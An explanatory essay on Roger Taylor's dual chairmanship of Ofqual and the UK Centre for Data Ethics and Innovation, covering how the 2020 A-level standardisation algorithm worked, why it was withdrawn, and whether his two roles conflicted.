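# Roger Taylor's two posts: the UK data ethics body and the 2020 exam algorithm

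## The two posts and the exam grades of August 2020

In August 2020 Roger Taylor chaired both Ofqual, the independent regulator of qualifications and exams in England, and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), an expert committee that the UK government set up in 2018 to advise it on data and artificial intelligence. The Covid-19 pandemic had stopped students from sitting their A-levels, the school-leaving exams on which most university offers in England depend. Ofqual used an algorithm to work out grades instead, and it lowered almost two in five of the grades that teachers had proposed. Ofqual abandoned the algorithm four days after the results came out.

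Critics then turned to Taylor's position, saying that his two posts conflicted, that Ofqual had ignored the CDEI's warnings about algorithms, and that the affair damaged the CDEI's credibility. A person could accept any one of these charges and reject the others. All three depend on each body's powers and on who decided what between March and August 2020.

### A regulator and an advisory committee

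Ofqual regulates the separate exam boards that set and mark exams. Under the *Apprenticeships, Skills, Children and Learning Act 2009*, it must ensure that qualifications reliably indicate what students know and can do, and that they indicate a consistent level of attainment over time. The Act also gives it a public confidence objective.

The Department for Education has influence over Ofqual but does not run it. The Education Secretary appoints the board, as Ofqual noted when it announced new members in 2019, and can also issue a formal direction on government policy, to which Ofqual must have regard. Taylor told MPs on 2 September, in the House of Commons Education Committee hearing *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children’s services* (2020), that Ofqual could decline a direction that directly contradicted its statutory duties but otherwise had to carry the policy out.

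The CDEI had no statutory basis and no powers over anyone. It belonged to a different ministry, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The department's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018) set it up as an advisory committee staffed by the department's civil servants. Its job was to look for risks and for gaps in regulation, set out good practice, and recommend action to government. The government promised to answer substantive recommendations within six months, but it did not promise to accept them. Ministers said they meant to put the committee on a statutory footing later.

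It is debatable how independent this made the CDEI. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Centre for Data Ethics (CDEI) 2 Year Strategy* (2019) uses the phrase "led by an independent board of experts", and the government asked for independent and impartial advice. But the chair answered to the Digital Secretary for the committee's performance and had to agree each year's work programme with the minister.

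Two parts of the CDEI's remit were relevant to the exam affair. Its terms of reference included giving regulators expert advice and support on the implications of data and AI, so Ofqual was one of the bodies it was meant to help. In the 2018 Autumn Budget, the government had also commissioned it to study potential bias in decisions made using algorithms.

### Taylor's appointments

Taylor had sat on Ofqual's board since 2012. Ofqual's *Review of appointments to board committees* (2015) records that the Education Secretary renewed his term for three years from the spring of 2015. The Department for Education's *New Ofqual chair announced* (2016), dated 16 December, named him as the next chair, and he took up the post in January 2017. He succeeded Amanda Spielman, who left to run Ofsted, the schools inspectorate.

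The CDEI post came eighteen months later. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Huge boost to UK's data capability* confirmed him as chair on 13 June 2018, though the government's official biography, *Roger Taylor*, dates the appointment from July. He had co-founded Dr Foster, a company that managed and analysed healthcare information. The June announcement also mentioned his experience of "leading advisory bodies, including Ofqual". Ofqual is a regulator, not an advisory body, but the mention shows that the department knew about Taylor's first post when it gave him the second. The Education Secretary reappointed him at Ofqual for three more years from January 2020, so he held both posts when the pandemic arrived.

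### How the model set a grade

In place of exams, Ofqual asked schools and colleges to give each student a centre assessment grade in every subject, meaning the grade the student would most likely have got in the cancelled exam. It also asked them to rank the students in each subject.

Ofqual judged the centre assessment grades too generous to award as they stood. They would have raised the share of A-level grades at A*, the top grade, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how students would perform on a good day. Some schools had also graded more generously than others. So Ofqual put the grades through a standardisation model, which it described in full in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, a technical report published on results day.

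For each A-level subject, the model started with the school's own results from 2017, 2018 and 2019 and worked out what share of students had reached each grade or better. In Ofqual's worked example, a school had 89 past students in a subject, and 42.7% of them had a B or better.

It then adjusted that record for the ability of the 2020 group, using results in GCSEs, the exams that students take at 16. From national data Ofqual calculated how students in each tenth of the GCSE range usually did in the subject. (In its illustration, 78.6% of students in the top tenth got at least an A, against 1.1% in the bottom tenth.) Applying this pattern to the school's past students gave one prediction, and applying it to the 2020 students gave another. The difference between the two moved the school's allocation up or down:

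P = c + r × (q − p)

Here c is the school's past percentage at a given grade or better, q is the national prediction for the 2020 group, and p is the same prediction for the earlier groups. The weight r is the proportion of students whose GCSE records Ofqual could match, in the past groups or the current one, whichever was lower. For grade B in the worked example, the result was 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3), or 47.5%. A student's GCSE results counted only towards the prediction for the group and did not determine that student's own grade.

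The model then used the teachers' rank order to assign grades. The example school had 35 students in 2020, and the model gave a B or better to the top 17, the nearest whole number to 47.5% of 35. Finally, the exam boards converted each student's position into a notional mark and set a single national boundary for each grade, so that overall results stayed close to the national prediction. This step could still change the grade of a student near a boundary.

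The teachers' proposed grades play no part in these steps. They mattered only for small groups, because a few past results are a poor guide to a few new students. Ofqual measured group size by the harmonic mean of the current entry and the total past entry, a kind of average that lies nearer to the smaller number. Below 5, students received their centre assessment grades. From 5 to 15, the model blended those grades with the statistical prediction and gave the teachers' grades less weight as the group grew. Above 15, it used only the statistical prediction.

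The model used the harmonic mean of the class size and the school's number of past entrants, so teachers' grades carried no weight in some classes of fewer than 15 students. Short accounts often simplify the rule to "fewer than 15 students", as Daan Kolkman did on the LSE Impact Blog on 26 August 2020. For an invented class of 8 at a school with 24 past entrants, the harmonic mean is 12, and the teachers' grades carry 30% of the weight. For an invented class of 10 at a school with 40 past entrants, the mean is 16, and the teachers' grades carry no weight. On the pattern of entries in 2019, about four-fifths of A-level entries were above the upper threshold.

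In a fuller example, also invented, 20 students take a subject at a school where 60 took it over the previous three years. Past results were 10% A, 30% B, 40% C and 20% D, and the 2020 group has much the same GCSE results as earlier groups, so the model allots two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds. The two students at the top of the teachers' ranking get the As. If the teachers had proposed six As, the students ranked third to sixth would drop to a B, however good their work was. If the GCSE adjustment had raised the school's share of As to 15%, the third student would have kept the A, but the other three would still have lost theirs.

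### From cancelled exams to withdrawn grades

Taylor told the House of Commons Education Committee that Ofqual had initially advised ministers to hold exams with social distancing, or failing that to delay them. Calculated grades were its third choice, and it had also considered a teacher certificate that would not try to replicate exam grades. On 18 March 2020 the Education Secretary, Gavin Williamson, announced that the exams would not go ahead. Taylor said there had been no further consultation with Ofqual. *Knowledge, Expertise and Policy in the Examinations crisis in England*, by Ozga, Baird and colleagues, supports him on this. A central government official, one of 16 people involved in the crisis who were interviewed for the paper, said that there had been no pandemic plan and that "everything was decided within 48 hours".

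The formal direction followed on 31 March. In *Direction under S 129(6) of the Apprenticeships, Skills, Children and Learning Act*, Williamson (2020) told Ofqual that students should receive calculated results based on their schools' judgements and other evidence, with an approach standardised across schools. Ofqual was to ensure, "as far as is possible", that grades followed "a similar profile to that in previous years". Ofqual's board met the next day and agreed to comply with the direction, according to the minutes, which Ofqual (2020) published with the discussion redacted.

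That instruction on the profile of grades ruled out a large rise in results, and so in practice ruled out awarding teachers' grades unadjusted, but it did not prescribe a particular algorithm. When the committee's chair, Robert Halfon, put it to Taylor that Ofqual had made the decisions on developing the algorithm entirely by itself, Taylor replied, "That is correct." Later in the hearing he spoke of "continuous collaboration" with the Department for Education, which sat with Ofqual and the exam boards on a programme board overseeing the work. The best reading seems to be that the two answers are consistent, with Ofqual formally responsible and the department watching closely.

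Ofqual and its technical advisers tested 11 candidate models in April and May by checking how well each would have predicted the 2019 results. On 22 May, after a consultation that drew more than 12,000 responses, Ofqual's *Exceptional arrangements for awarding qualifications this summer* confirmed that students would get calculated grades. In June, schools sent in over five million grades and rank positions for GCSEs and A-levels. Before results day, Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020), dated 27 July, warned schools that "a substantial number of students" would have at least one grade adjusted.

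The A-level results came out on Thursday 13 August. Ofqual reported that the model had lowered 39.1% of the 718,276 grades, nearly all of them by a single grade. It had raised 2.2% and left 58.7% unchanged. The national results were slightly better than in 2019, with the share of grades at A or above up by 2.4 percentage points, but some students had lost university places. Hundreds of students protested outside the Department for Education. Whether the model was fair or accurate is disputed.

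By then ministers had already changed the policy once. Scotland had given up its own standardised grades that week, and Williamson responded by adding a new ground for appeal in England. In a second *Direction under S 129(6) of the Apprenticeships, Skills, Children and Learning Act* (2020), dated 13 August, he told Ofqual to let schools appeal for any student whose calculated grade was lower than their grade in a valid mock exam, and left Ofqual to define "valid". Ofqual had advised him that it could not be confident of doing this within its legal duties.

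Most of what is known about that weekend comes from Taylor's evidence to the House of Commons Education Committee, and he was a party to the dispute. By his account, Ofqual published its criteria for mock appeals at about three o'clock on Saturday 15 August, having agreed them with the department and, as he understood it, with Williamson's office. Between seven and eight that evening, Williamson phoned Sally Collier, the chief regulator and head of Ofqual's staff, to say that the criteria were not in line with government policy. Collier replied that she could not reverse the board's decision. Williamson then phoned Taylor, who defended the criteria but convened the board at around ten o'clock. Ofqual took the criteria down that night.

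The board now thought that the situation was getting out of control. Taylor estimated that the appeals would leave 85% or 90% of students with what amounted to their centre assessment grade, but a small number who could not use this route might miss out, and the process could take so long that students would lose their university places. On the Sunday evening Ofqual decided to give everyone the centre assessment grade, and the decision became public on Monday 17 August. Three days later, Ofqual's *Changes to awarding of GCSE, AS and A level, Extended Project Qualification* (2020) confirmed that students whose calculated grade was higher would keep it. The March direction had been meant to prevent a large rise in results, but the share of top A-level grades rose from 25.2% to 37.7%, by the estimate that Ozga and colleagues give.

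Collier resigned on 25 August. Ofqual (2020) announced that she had decided new leadership would better oversee the next stage of the work, and that the board supported her decision. Glenys Stacey, who had run Ofqual from 2011 to 2016, temporarily replaced her. After Stacey left Ofqual, ministers had appointed her to the board of the CDEI, as the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport announced in November 2018 in *Stellar new board appointed to lead world-first Centre for Data Ethics*. Spielman, Taylor's predecessor as chair, returned to lead a new committee overseeing Ofqual's work until the end of the year. Ofqual also announced that Taylor would remain its chair. He stayed at the CDEI as well.

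## Was holding both posts a conflict of interest?

Eight days after the A-level results, a member of the steering group for the CDEI's work on bias called Taylor's two posts a conflict. Officials use "conflict of interest" for several quite different situations, so whether she was right depends partly on which meaning is used.

### What counts as a conflict

*Conflicts of interest* (2015), by Parliament's spending auditors at the National Audit Office, defines a conflict of interest as a situation in which "a secondary interest" could distort how a person judges or acts in a given role. That risk is enough for a conflict to exist, even if nobody has benefited or made a bad decision.

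The plainest conflict of interest involves private gain, as when a school trustee votes to give a contract to a firm that the trustee owns. A conflict of roles involves no such gain. Someone who sits on a hospital's board and on a panel that inspects hospitals has a conflict of roles when the panel inspects that hospital, even if both posts are unpaid. The New Zealand Office of the Auditor-General's *Conflict of roles* advises officials in such cases to focus more on whether the two organisations' interests conflict than on whether the person has a personal stake.

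A conflict can also be merely apparent, where a reasonable outsider would suspect that something had swayed an official even though nothing had. The National Audit Office counts this as a conflict too, because suspicion alone can undermine public confidence. An official can declare a conflict of any kind and agree how to handle it, usually by stepping aside from the decision (recusal). The auditors regarded conflicts as an unavoidable part of management and thought it unreasonable to try to eliminate them all. UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, likewise cautions in its policy *Conflicts of interests* that a conflict does not necessarily imply wrongdoing.

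The Cabinet Office's *Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies June 2019* (2019) set out the UK rules in force in 2020. It covered the boards of non-ministerial departments, including Ofqual's, but its list of bodies did not mention expert committees inside a ministry, such as the CDEI. The code was stricter about private interests than about other posts. Board members had to ensure that no conflict arose, or could reasonably seem to arise, between their public duties and private interests. For "any other roles you hold", they had to consider whether a conflict arose, take advice from the appointing department on managing it, and agree the arrangement with the organisation.

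They also had to stay out of any discussion where a non-financial interest "might suggest a danger of bias". The code did not specify whether a second public post was such an interest. But it required officials to declare any interest that a reasonable member of the public would think might influence their words, actions or decisions, and chairing another public body in the same field seems to meet that test. The code did not bar one person from chairing two bodies, but Taylor had to be open about the second post and stand aside if his two duties conflicted.

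### What Taylor had declared

Taylor disclosed his other post when he was reappointed chair of Ofqual. The Department for Education's *Ofqual Chair Reappointment* announced a three-year term from 1 January 2020, at £43,400 for about two days a week. It reported that he had declared no political activity and no conflicts, "other than chairing the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation". Read literally, this makes the CDEI post a declared conflict, though it may only be a standard way of mentioning another appointment. The notice contains nothing about how Taylor or the department would handle a matter that concerned both bodies.

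MPs had asked about Taylor's several posts before, but only about the workload. On 5 February 2019, Norman Lamb, chair of the Science and Technology Committee, asked whether he could manage the CDEI, Ofqual and a role at the probation inspectorate (*Oral evidence*, 2019). Taylor put the CDEI at two or three days a week and Ofqual at one or two. He had spoken to Sally Collier, Ofqual's chief regulator, before applying to the CDEI, and he thought she was "very comfortable" with the arrangement. This offers little reassurance, because Collier ran the staff of a regulator whose board he chaired.

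Nothing on record suggests that Taylor stood to make money from the exam model, so any conflict would have been between his two roles.

### Who objected

The critic on the steering group was Anna Thomas, co-founder and director of the Institute for the Future of Work. *Algorithms and Equality* (Thomas, 2020) is mainly about the lack of accountability for Ofqual's algorithm and the lack of a proper assessment of its effect on equality. Thomas mentioned Taylor's two posts in only one sentence, in a passage urging ministries to work more closely together. She argued that if they had done so, they would have noticed "obvious obstacles or conflicts, such as the dual role of the Ofqual Chair".

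She criticised the departments that had allowed the overlap. She did not accuse Taylor of acting improperly or say which decision the overlap might have affected. Still, she had some inside knowledge of the CDEI, and she disclosed in the article her place on the steering group.

Others noticed that Taylor held both posts but accused him of inconsistency rather than a conflict of interest. Byline Times (2020) reported on 17 August that he had not followed his own advice about algorithms, and Steerpike made much the same point in the Spectator's gossip column, in *Ofqual boss’s algorithm malfunction*. That criticism would apply equally if the two posts had been compatible.

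The Education Committee did not take the matter up. None of the questions in UK Parliament's published transcript of the hearing on 2 September 2020 (questions 943 to 1059) is about the CDEI. Robert Halfon put it to Taylor that Ofqual had known its model disadvantaged large colleges and had found no solution, and asked why it had not sought help. Helping regulators with algorithms was part of the CDEI's remit, but no MP asked Taylor whether he had thought of turning to the other body he chaired. Taylor therefore never had to answer the charge at the hearing, but this does not clear him, as the committee was busy with the model itself and with who in government had decided what.

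### Testing the argument

Thomas did not set out her reasoning, but the case for a conflict can be put in three premises:

1. The CDEI's job was to advise on the use of algorithms, including their use by public bodies.
2. Ofqual's standardisation model was an algorithm used by a public body.
3. A chair cannot freely judge a system that he also oversaw.

If all three are true, Taylor could not do the whole of his job at the CDEI while he chaired Ofqual.

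The CDEI's definition covered any process in which an algorithm makes a decision or "meaningfully assists" it. Ofqual's model clearly fit this definition because it made most of the decisions outright.

The CDEI's job included advising on public algorithms, but this is weaker evidence of a conflict than it seems, because the CDEI had no duty to assess any particular algorithm and no power to inspect Ofqual. When the MP Darren Jones asked Taylor in 2019 what powers he would have if a ministry refused to cooperate, he answered "None", except that he could say publicly that the CDEI had a concern and could not look into it. He also told the committee that regulators should not expect a "hit team" to come and sort out their problems, at least in the first year. If the CDEI had been Ofqual's inspector, chairing both would have been a conflict from the start. Because it was only an adviser, the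 conflict would begin when it took up a subject involving Ofqual, or should have done so.

The CDEI probably should have taken up the exam algorithm, judging by Taylor's own description of its job. He told the same MPs that it needed to respond promptly to matters of public concern, which the algorithm plainly was in August 2020, and that an independent adviser must be able to tell government about "things that you have done that you should not have done".

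There was also an earlier opportunity. According to the published minutes of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) board meeting of 30 April, staff were building a repository of ways in which AI and data-driven technology were being used to soften the impact of the pandemic. A model that replaced cancelled exams would seem to belong in it, and Ofqual was testing its candidate models in those weeks. But exams appear in neither these minutes nor those of the 27 May meeting. The reason may be innocent. The CDEI had lent staff to NHSX, the health service's technology unit, and was supporting the ethics board for the contact-tracing app, so it might have overlooked exams under any chair.

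Few people would defend a chair judging his own system, but the usual remedy is for him to stand aside on that subject, and the CDEI had other board members who could have taken over. The conflict over the exam algorithm therefore does not show that Taylor should never have held both posts. The two jobs were compatible most of the time, and Ofqual, a regulator that relies heavily on statistics, might benefit from a chair who thinks about data ethics.

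The answer therefore depends on the date. The Victorian Public Sector Commission's *Definition*, written for officials in Victoria, Australia, distinguishes an actual conflict from a potential one, which is foreseeable but has not yet arisen. In 2018 and 2019 it is hard to name a decision on which Ofqual's and the CDEI's interests differed. There was a potential conflict once Ofqual began work on its model in the spring of 2020, and it became an actual one after 13 August, because Ofqual had a model to defend and the CDEI had good reason to give a frank account of it. By then Taylor's reputation also depended on how people judged Ofqual, which is a personal interest even though no money is involved.

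### The bias review

The best place to look for effects of the conflict is the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making*, its main work on unfair algorithms. The review came out on 27 November 2020, three months after Ofqual withdrew the grades.

The review examined recruitment, financial services, policing and local government, but not education. The CDEI explained that all four sectors make many decisions that seriously affect people, had a growing interest in algorithms, and showed evidence of past bias. It called them a representative sample and did not claim that they had the highest risk of bias.

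Taylor cannot have steered this choice away from Ofqual's model, because the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) made the choice before the pandemic, when the model did not exist. The review was nearly finished by 19 March 2020, the day after ministers cancelled the exams. CDEI minutes show that the board agreed that day to postpone publication because of the pandemic, but to keep the text ready to publish at any point.

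It is harder to tell what happened to the text after August. In the section on scope, the CDEI wrote that it had not been able to treat several recent events "in full depth": the exam awards, the pandemic, Black Lives Matter and a Court of Appeal ruling on South Wales Police's use of facial recognition. In a footnote to that sentence, it disclosed that Taylor also chaired Ofqual and that, after the exam controversy, he had "stepped away from involvement in any changes made to the final version". It added that the CDEI had played no direct part in assessing Ofqual's approach, and that it understood several regulators to be looking into the matter.

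Taylor recused himself, at least in part, and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) published the recusal, but it is difficult to tell from the CDEI's minutes when it began or how far it went. On 24 September, according to the minutes, he chaired the board meeting that discussed the review's key messages and recommendations, and he opened the item. The board noted that the review should make clear that being unbiased is not enough to make a technology fair or ethical, a point with an obvious bearing on the exam grades. The minutes record that members declared some new interests but do not specify them, and they do not mention anyone stepping aside.

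Like Taylor, Glenys Stacey, by then Ofqual's acting chief regulator, had roles in both bodies. Ofqual's *Minutes Board Meeting* for 16 September lists both as attending, and eight days later they were two of the twelve members at the CDEI's meeting.

That meeting also agreed that the whole board should write the preface, which was published under the name "The Board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation". As a result, no preface discussing the exam results appeared under Taylor's name alone, although the minutes do not give that as the reason. He chaired the board again on 26 November, when staff told members that the review would come out the next day. The Centre's published minutes of that meeting mention a role in the communications plan for another board member, Adrian Weller of the Alan Turing Institute.

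The footnote has no date, so Taylor may have stepped away only after the September meeting, or he may have gone on chairing while others handled the drafting. The minutes of five of the six board meetings between March and November 2020 contain no recusal by Taylor. The remaining meeting, held between late May and late September, is unaccounted for. The spring minutes record no declared interests, but that means little because his Ofqual post was long-standing and public.

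The register of interests does not settle the question either. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) first published *CDEI Advisory Board* (2020) on 1 May 2020, but later versions overwrote it, and the version updated in November 2022 covers a later board, without Taylor. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport lists a conflicts policy among the CDEI's publications, but that policy dates only from October 2021.

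The review's discussion of the exams is mild. A short case study lists several kinds of fairness that were at stake, including fairness between year groups, between schools and to individual students. It does not name Ofqual or judge whether the model achieved any of them. The review is firmer about South Wales Police. It describes the force's failure to check whether its software was biased, and suggests that public bodies have a general duty to make such checks. The CDEI could still have added material about the exams, since it had time to include new polling from October.

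The CDEI had reason to be careful about the exam grades, because regulators were still examining them and it had no part in their inquiries, whereas a court had already ruled against South Wales Police. The minutes do not show Taylor asking for gentler treatment of Ofqual. But a conflict of interest might have led to the same case study, and readers in November 2020 could not tell from the footnote when Taylor had stood aside. The CDEI could have removed much of that doubt by having another member chair the September item and recording this in the minutes.

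## Did Ofqual ignore the CDEI's own warnings?

On 17 August 2020, the day the public learned that Ofqual had dropped the algorithm, Byline Times' *Exams Watchdog Boss Flouted Concerns on Algorithm Bias Raised in his Own Report* accused Taylor of "unequivocally" breaking the CDEI's advice. In the Spectator, Steerpike noted that Taylor had led a study that warned algorithms could entrench bias, and that Ofqual had then marked students down because of their schools' past results.

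### What the CDEI had written

Both articles relied on the interim report that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) published on 19 July 2019 as an update on its progress and its "emerging insights". The CDEI did not publish its recommendations until November 2020. When Ofqual designed its model, the CDEI had therefore described the risks but had not yet recommended what public bodies should do about them. Byline Times overstated the interim report by calling it advice, and schools were not among the sectors under review.

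The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) also saw benefits in algorithms. In the summary Steerpike quoted from, it wrote that well-designed algorithms "can reduce human bias", then reported concerns that they might entrench or worsen it "without proper oversight".

Still, several of its points apply to the exam grades. Byline Times quoted a passage about algorithms that reinforce bias because of "biases in underlying datasets", and another about socio-economic background, which people may consider an unfair basis for a decision even though the law may not protect it. The law firm Clifford Chance's *Regulating robots* (2019) explains in its account of the interim report that removing sensitive data does not solve the problem, because other data can act as a proxy, such as a postcode for race. Organisations also need the sensitive data to check their results for bias.

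The CDEI thought citizens would need "a certain level of transparency about the performance of algorithms" to trust them. It suggested that outside auditors might have to verify organisations' claims, according to the industry body techUK's *CDEI publish interim report on algorithmic bias in decision-making*. Computer Weekly's *CDEI publishes reports on online targeting and bias in algo decisions* quotes the CDEI as writing that human accountability would be "critical regardless of context", though the CDEI called this a hypothesis it still had to test.

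### Past results and poorer students

Byline Times argued that the algorithm lowered grades at comprehensives because private schools had done better in the past, and that private pupils "had their results bumped up". But the model compared each school with its own record, so strong results at private schools did not lower grades at comprehensives, and it raised only 2.2% of A-level grades across all types of school. Byline Times was right, though, that an outstanding student at a school with weak past results could fare badly, because the model might not allot that school any top grades.

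The Department for Education's figures gave critics better evidence. Robert Halfon quoted them to Taylor at the House of Commons Education Committee hearing on 2 September. Between the teachers' grades and the model's, the share of grades at C or better fell by 10.42 percentage points for poorer students and by 8.34 points for better-off students. (These numbers are much smaller than the 39.1% of grades that the model lowered, because a drop from A to B does not affect the share at C or better.)

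Ofqual replied that its model had not widened the gap between rich and poor. Michelle Meadows, its director of research, told the committee that the results of different groups had changed about as little as in previous years.

Both claims can be true because they compare the final grades with different baselines. Suppose that in a normal year 74% of poorer students' grades and 82% of better-off students' grades are C or better, a gap of 8 points. Teachers then propose 84% and 90%, which narrows the gap to 6 points. A model that restores the normal results takes 10 points from the poorer group and 8 from the better-off group, and the gap returns to 8. Poorer students lose more relative to their teachers' proposals, but the gap is no wider than in a normal year.

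According to Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group*, better-off students lost more than poorer students at A and A*, but less at lower grades. Taylor was therefore right to tell MPs that strong candidates from disadvantaged communities did relatively better with the model than without it. His claim that the same was true of poorer students in general was less well supported, because the department's figures for grade C or better suggest the opposite.

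Ofqual's checks dealt with only part of the CDEI's concern. Ofqual looked for signs that the algorithm was widening inequality and found none. But an algorithm can also entrench inequality by reproducing it, and Ofqual's model did so by design. Taylor told the committee that Ofqual was trying to replicate the most likely exam results, including "the consequences of differences in educational opportunity", and that it would have been inappropriate to correct for them. That is a reasonable position for an exam regulator, because real exams reproduce the same differences.

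Ofqual did not ignore the risk of bias. It had data on students' backgrounds, ran the checks and published them. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, a March 2021 review of the grading models of all four UK nations, confirms that attainment gaps did not widen. Ofqual had reached the same conclusion in 2020 from a further analysis, which Schools Week's *Exams 2020* reported. The statistics watchdog also found that there had been little public discussion beforehand of how past patterns might affect the results, and it considered the belief that poorer students had lost out a key cause of the discontent. Ofqual could have done more to explain this.

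Taylor's claim that standardising reduced private schools' advantage also depends on whether the results are compared with 2019 or with teachers' grades alone. In *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*, Taylor conceded that the exemption for very small classes had helped private schools in particular. At the hearing, the MP Tom Hunt complained that A and A* grades had risen significantly at private schools but not at comprehensives. Taylor replied that private schools would have had an even larger advantage if Ofqual had not standardised grades.

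Teachers' grades had biases of their own. *Pupils with graduate parents received an unfair advantage in their A-level results* (Anders, Macmillan and colleagues, 2021) used a survey by University College London and the London School of Economics, and found that these pupils appeared to have benefited unfairly when teachers' grades replaced the model's. On the LSE blog, the researchers suggested that graduate parents might be more likely to lobby schools, or that teachers might favour their children without realising it. However, they found no difference between pupils who were eligible for free school meals and those who were not. Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* found that candidates at schools in the most deprived areas received relatively higher grades, though the effect was marginal. Taylor was right that teachers' grades were not neutral, but this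 evidence does not show that they generally favoured richer students over poorer ones.

### What Ofqual kept back

The critics have a stronger case on openness, although Byline Times overstated it by suggesting that Ofqual had consulted few teachers or students. Thousands responded to the spring consultation, but they commented on the principles of the model before Ofqual had finished it. The Office for Statistics Regulation found that where regulators did test whether the public would accept their approach, they mostly asked about how grades would be calculated, not how the approach would affect individuals.

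In July the Education Committee told Ofqual to publish the model immediately so that others could scrutinise it. Ofqual released some information that month but published the full model only on results day. Meadows told the committee that the missing parts were "essentially the algebra" and the definition of a small centre. Without these, a school could not work out what would happen to its students.

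Taylor gave two reasons for the delay. Schools that saw the formula before submitting their grades might have adjusted them to suit it. In Schools Week's *It was painful personally to me to have been involved*, he described "a risk of it leading to gaming". Once schools had submitted their grades, they could have used the formula to work out students' results early. The gaming argument is sound, but it no longer applied after the June deadline for grades. Neither reason would have prevented Ofqual from showing the model to independent statisticians in confidence.

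Ofqual consulted outside experts, but the Royal Statistical Society, the professional body for statisticians, objected to its terms. On 14 August the society asked the Office for Statistics Regulation to investigate. Research Live's *Ofqual hits back at RSS A-level criticisms* describes the dispute over a confidentiality agreement, which the society said would have stopped its fellows from commenting on the chosen model. In a letter of 21 August, Taylor replied that the agreement covered only confidential information shared within the advisory group, left members free to comment in general terms, and was "normal and entirely ethical". He also published the agreement. Stian Westlake, the society's chief executive, answered that lawyers had found it broadly worded, and that it would have covered anything Ofqual discussed in private and chose not to publish.

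The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Members could criticise the model in public, but until results day they could not have used the unpublished details that would have made their criticism useful. Ofqual's advisory group had ten members, including one from the society's education policy group, so Ofqual did get some outside challenge. But the Office for Statistics Regulation found limited agreement among professional statisticians about the methods, and thought wider technical challenge might have helped.

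Ofqual was not especially secretive about its algorithm compared with other government bodies. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2020) credited it with "a relatively high degree of openness" and worried more about systems that the public knows less about. The little that Ofqual released in July was enough for Huy Duong, who had been sending it warnings based on data from an Oxford school, to estimate from a single slide that the model would lower nearly 40% of A-level grades. The Guardian reported his estimate, which proved correct, on 7 August.

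Duong agreed with Taylor that publishing the algorithm could have led to gaming. In a comment on the Schools Week interview, he argued that Ofqual should instead have disclosed how often the model got grades wrong in testing. This seems the strongest form of the charge against Ofqual, because schools could hardly have gamed a table of error rates, and in 2019 the CDEI had called for transparency about performance.

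### How accurate the grades were

Meadows told the House of Commons Education Committee that in Ofqual's tests on the 2019 results, the model came within one grade of the real A-level result 98% of the time, well above the usual benchmark of 90%. Taylor also gave a figure of 98%, but his was the share of 2020 grades within one grade of the teachers' proposals. Neither figure is very reassuring, because a student can lose a university place over one grade, and Taylor's 98% includes nearly all the grades that the model lowered in August.

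The model did much worse at predicting the exact grade. Duong used the technical report that Ofqual published on results day to put the error rate in testing at about 35% for A-level biology and about 50% for French. In biology, he put the chance of a wrong grade higher for smaller groups, at 45% in a cohort of 24 students compared with almost 35% in a cohort of 49. Taylor told MPs that roughly a third of students would probably get a grade one higher or lower than they would have got in an exam. Halfon pointed out that the tests assumed schools would rank their students perfectly. Meadows said that teachers were extremely good at ranking but accepted that there would be some mistakes, so the true error rate was probably higher.

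Meadows took some comfort in the model being about as accurate as ordinary marking, where a second senior examiner would often give a different grade. But a student who disputes an examiner's grade can at least point to an exam script.

Ofqual's much lower figure of 0.2% covers only anomalous results. To find them, Ofqual looked for schools where the teachers' grades were realistic overall but one student's proposed grade was far from the rest. Such a student might well be an exception whom the school's record could not predict. Of the 718,276 A-level grades, 0.2% is about 1,400 and a third is about 240,000. Ofqual could identify likely cases in the smaller group but had no way of finding most of the others.

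Ofqual did not correct even the anomalies before results day. Taylor said the legal advice was clear that extra rules to fix them would have involved arbitrary judgements that Ofqual could not justify. Ofqual planned for the exam boards to contact the affected students and encourage them to appeal. The Office for Statistics Regulation thought that public concern about such cases was predictable and that regulators should examine them as part of quality assurance.

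Taylor used an example to explain to MPs why the public rejected the grades. In it, 1,000 students each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them would do worse on the day and get a B. A model designed to match a normal year must also give 200 of them a B, but without an exam it has to choose them by formula. All 1,000 can reasonably think of themselves as A-grade students, and none will accept being one of the 200.

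Taylor's arithmetic can be extended to count the wrong grades, assuming that the teachers' ranking gives no clue about who would have had a bad day. Of the 200 students whose grades the model lowers, 80%, or 160, would have got an A in the exam. Of the 800 who keep their A, 20%, also 160, would have missed it. The model awards the right number of As, but 320 of the 1,000 students get the wrong grade. That is close to Taylor's estimate of a third, though the match may be a coincidence.

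If all 1,000 students received an A, only 200 would have the wrong grade, and all of those errors would be in the student's favour, but there would be 200 more As than usual. In this example, the requirement to keep overall results steady makes individual grades less accurate. A more informative ranking would reduce the errors, but no ranking could predict exactly who would have a bad day.

### Taylor's later defence

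Taylor left Ofqual at the end of 2020. His essay on the affair, *Is the algorithm working for us?* (Taylor, 2021), published the following June, argues that the algorithm was unbiased and did what people had asked of it, but that what they had asked for was unfair. In the Schools Week interview he called the task "an unsolvable problem" and distinguished accuracy from legitimacy. He said people will not accept a prediction, however good, in place of a chance to prove themselves. He thought policymakers should have let grades rise and offered more university places.

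There is good evidence that a different formula would not have saved the policy. At the hearing, Halfon pressed Taylor about warnings from Jon Coles, an outside critic who wanted teachers' grades to count for more. Taylor replied that Scotland's approach had been much closer to what Coles wanted, and its results had been no more acceptable. The Office for Statistics Regulation observed that the four nations had used different models and none had won public confidence.

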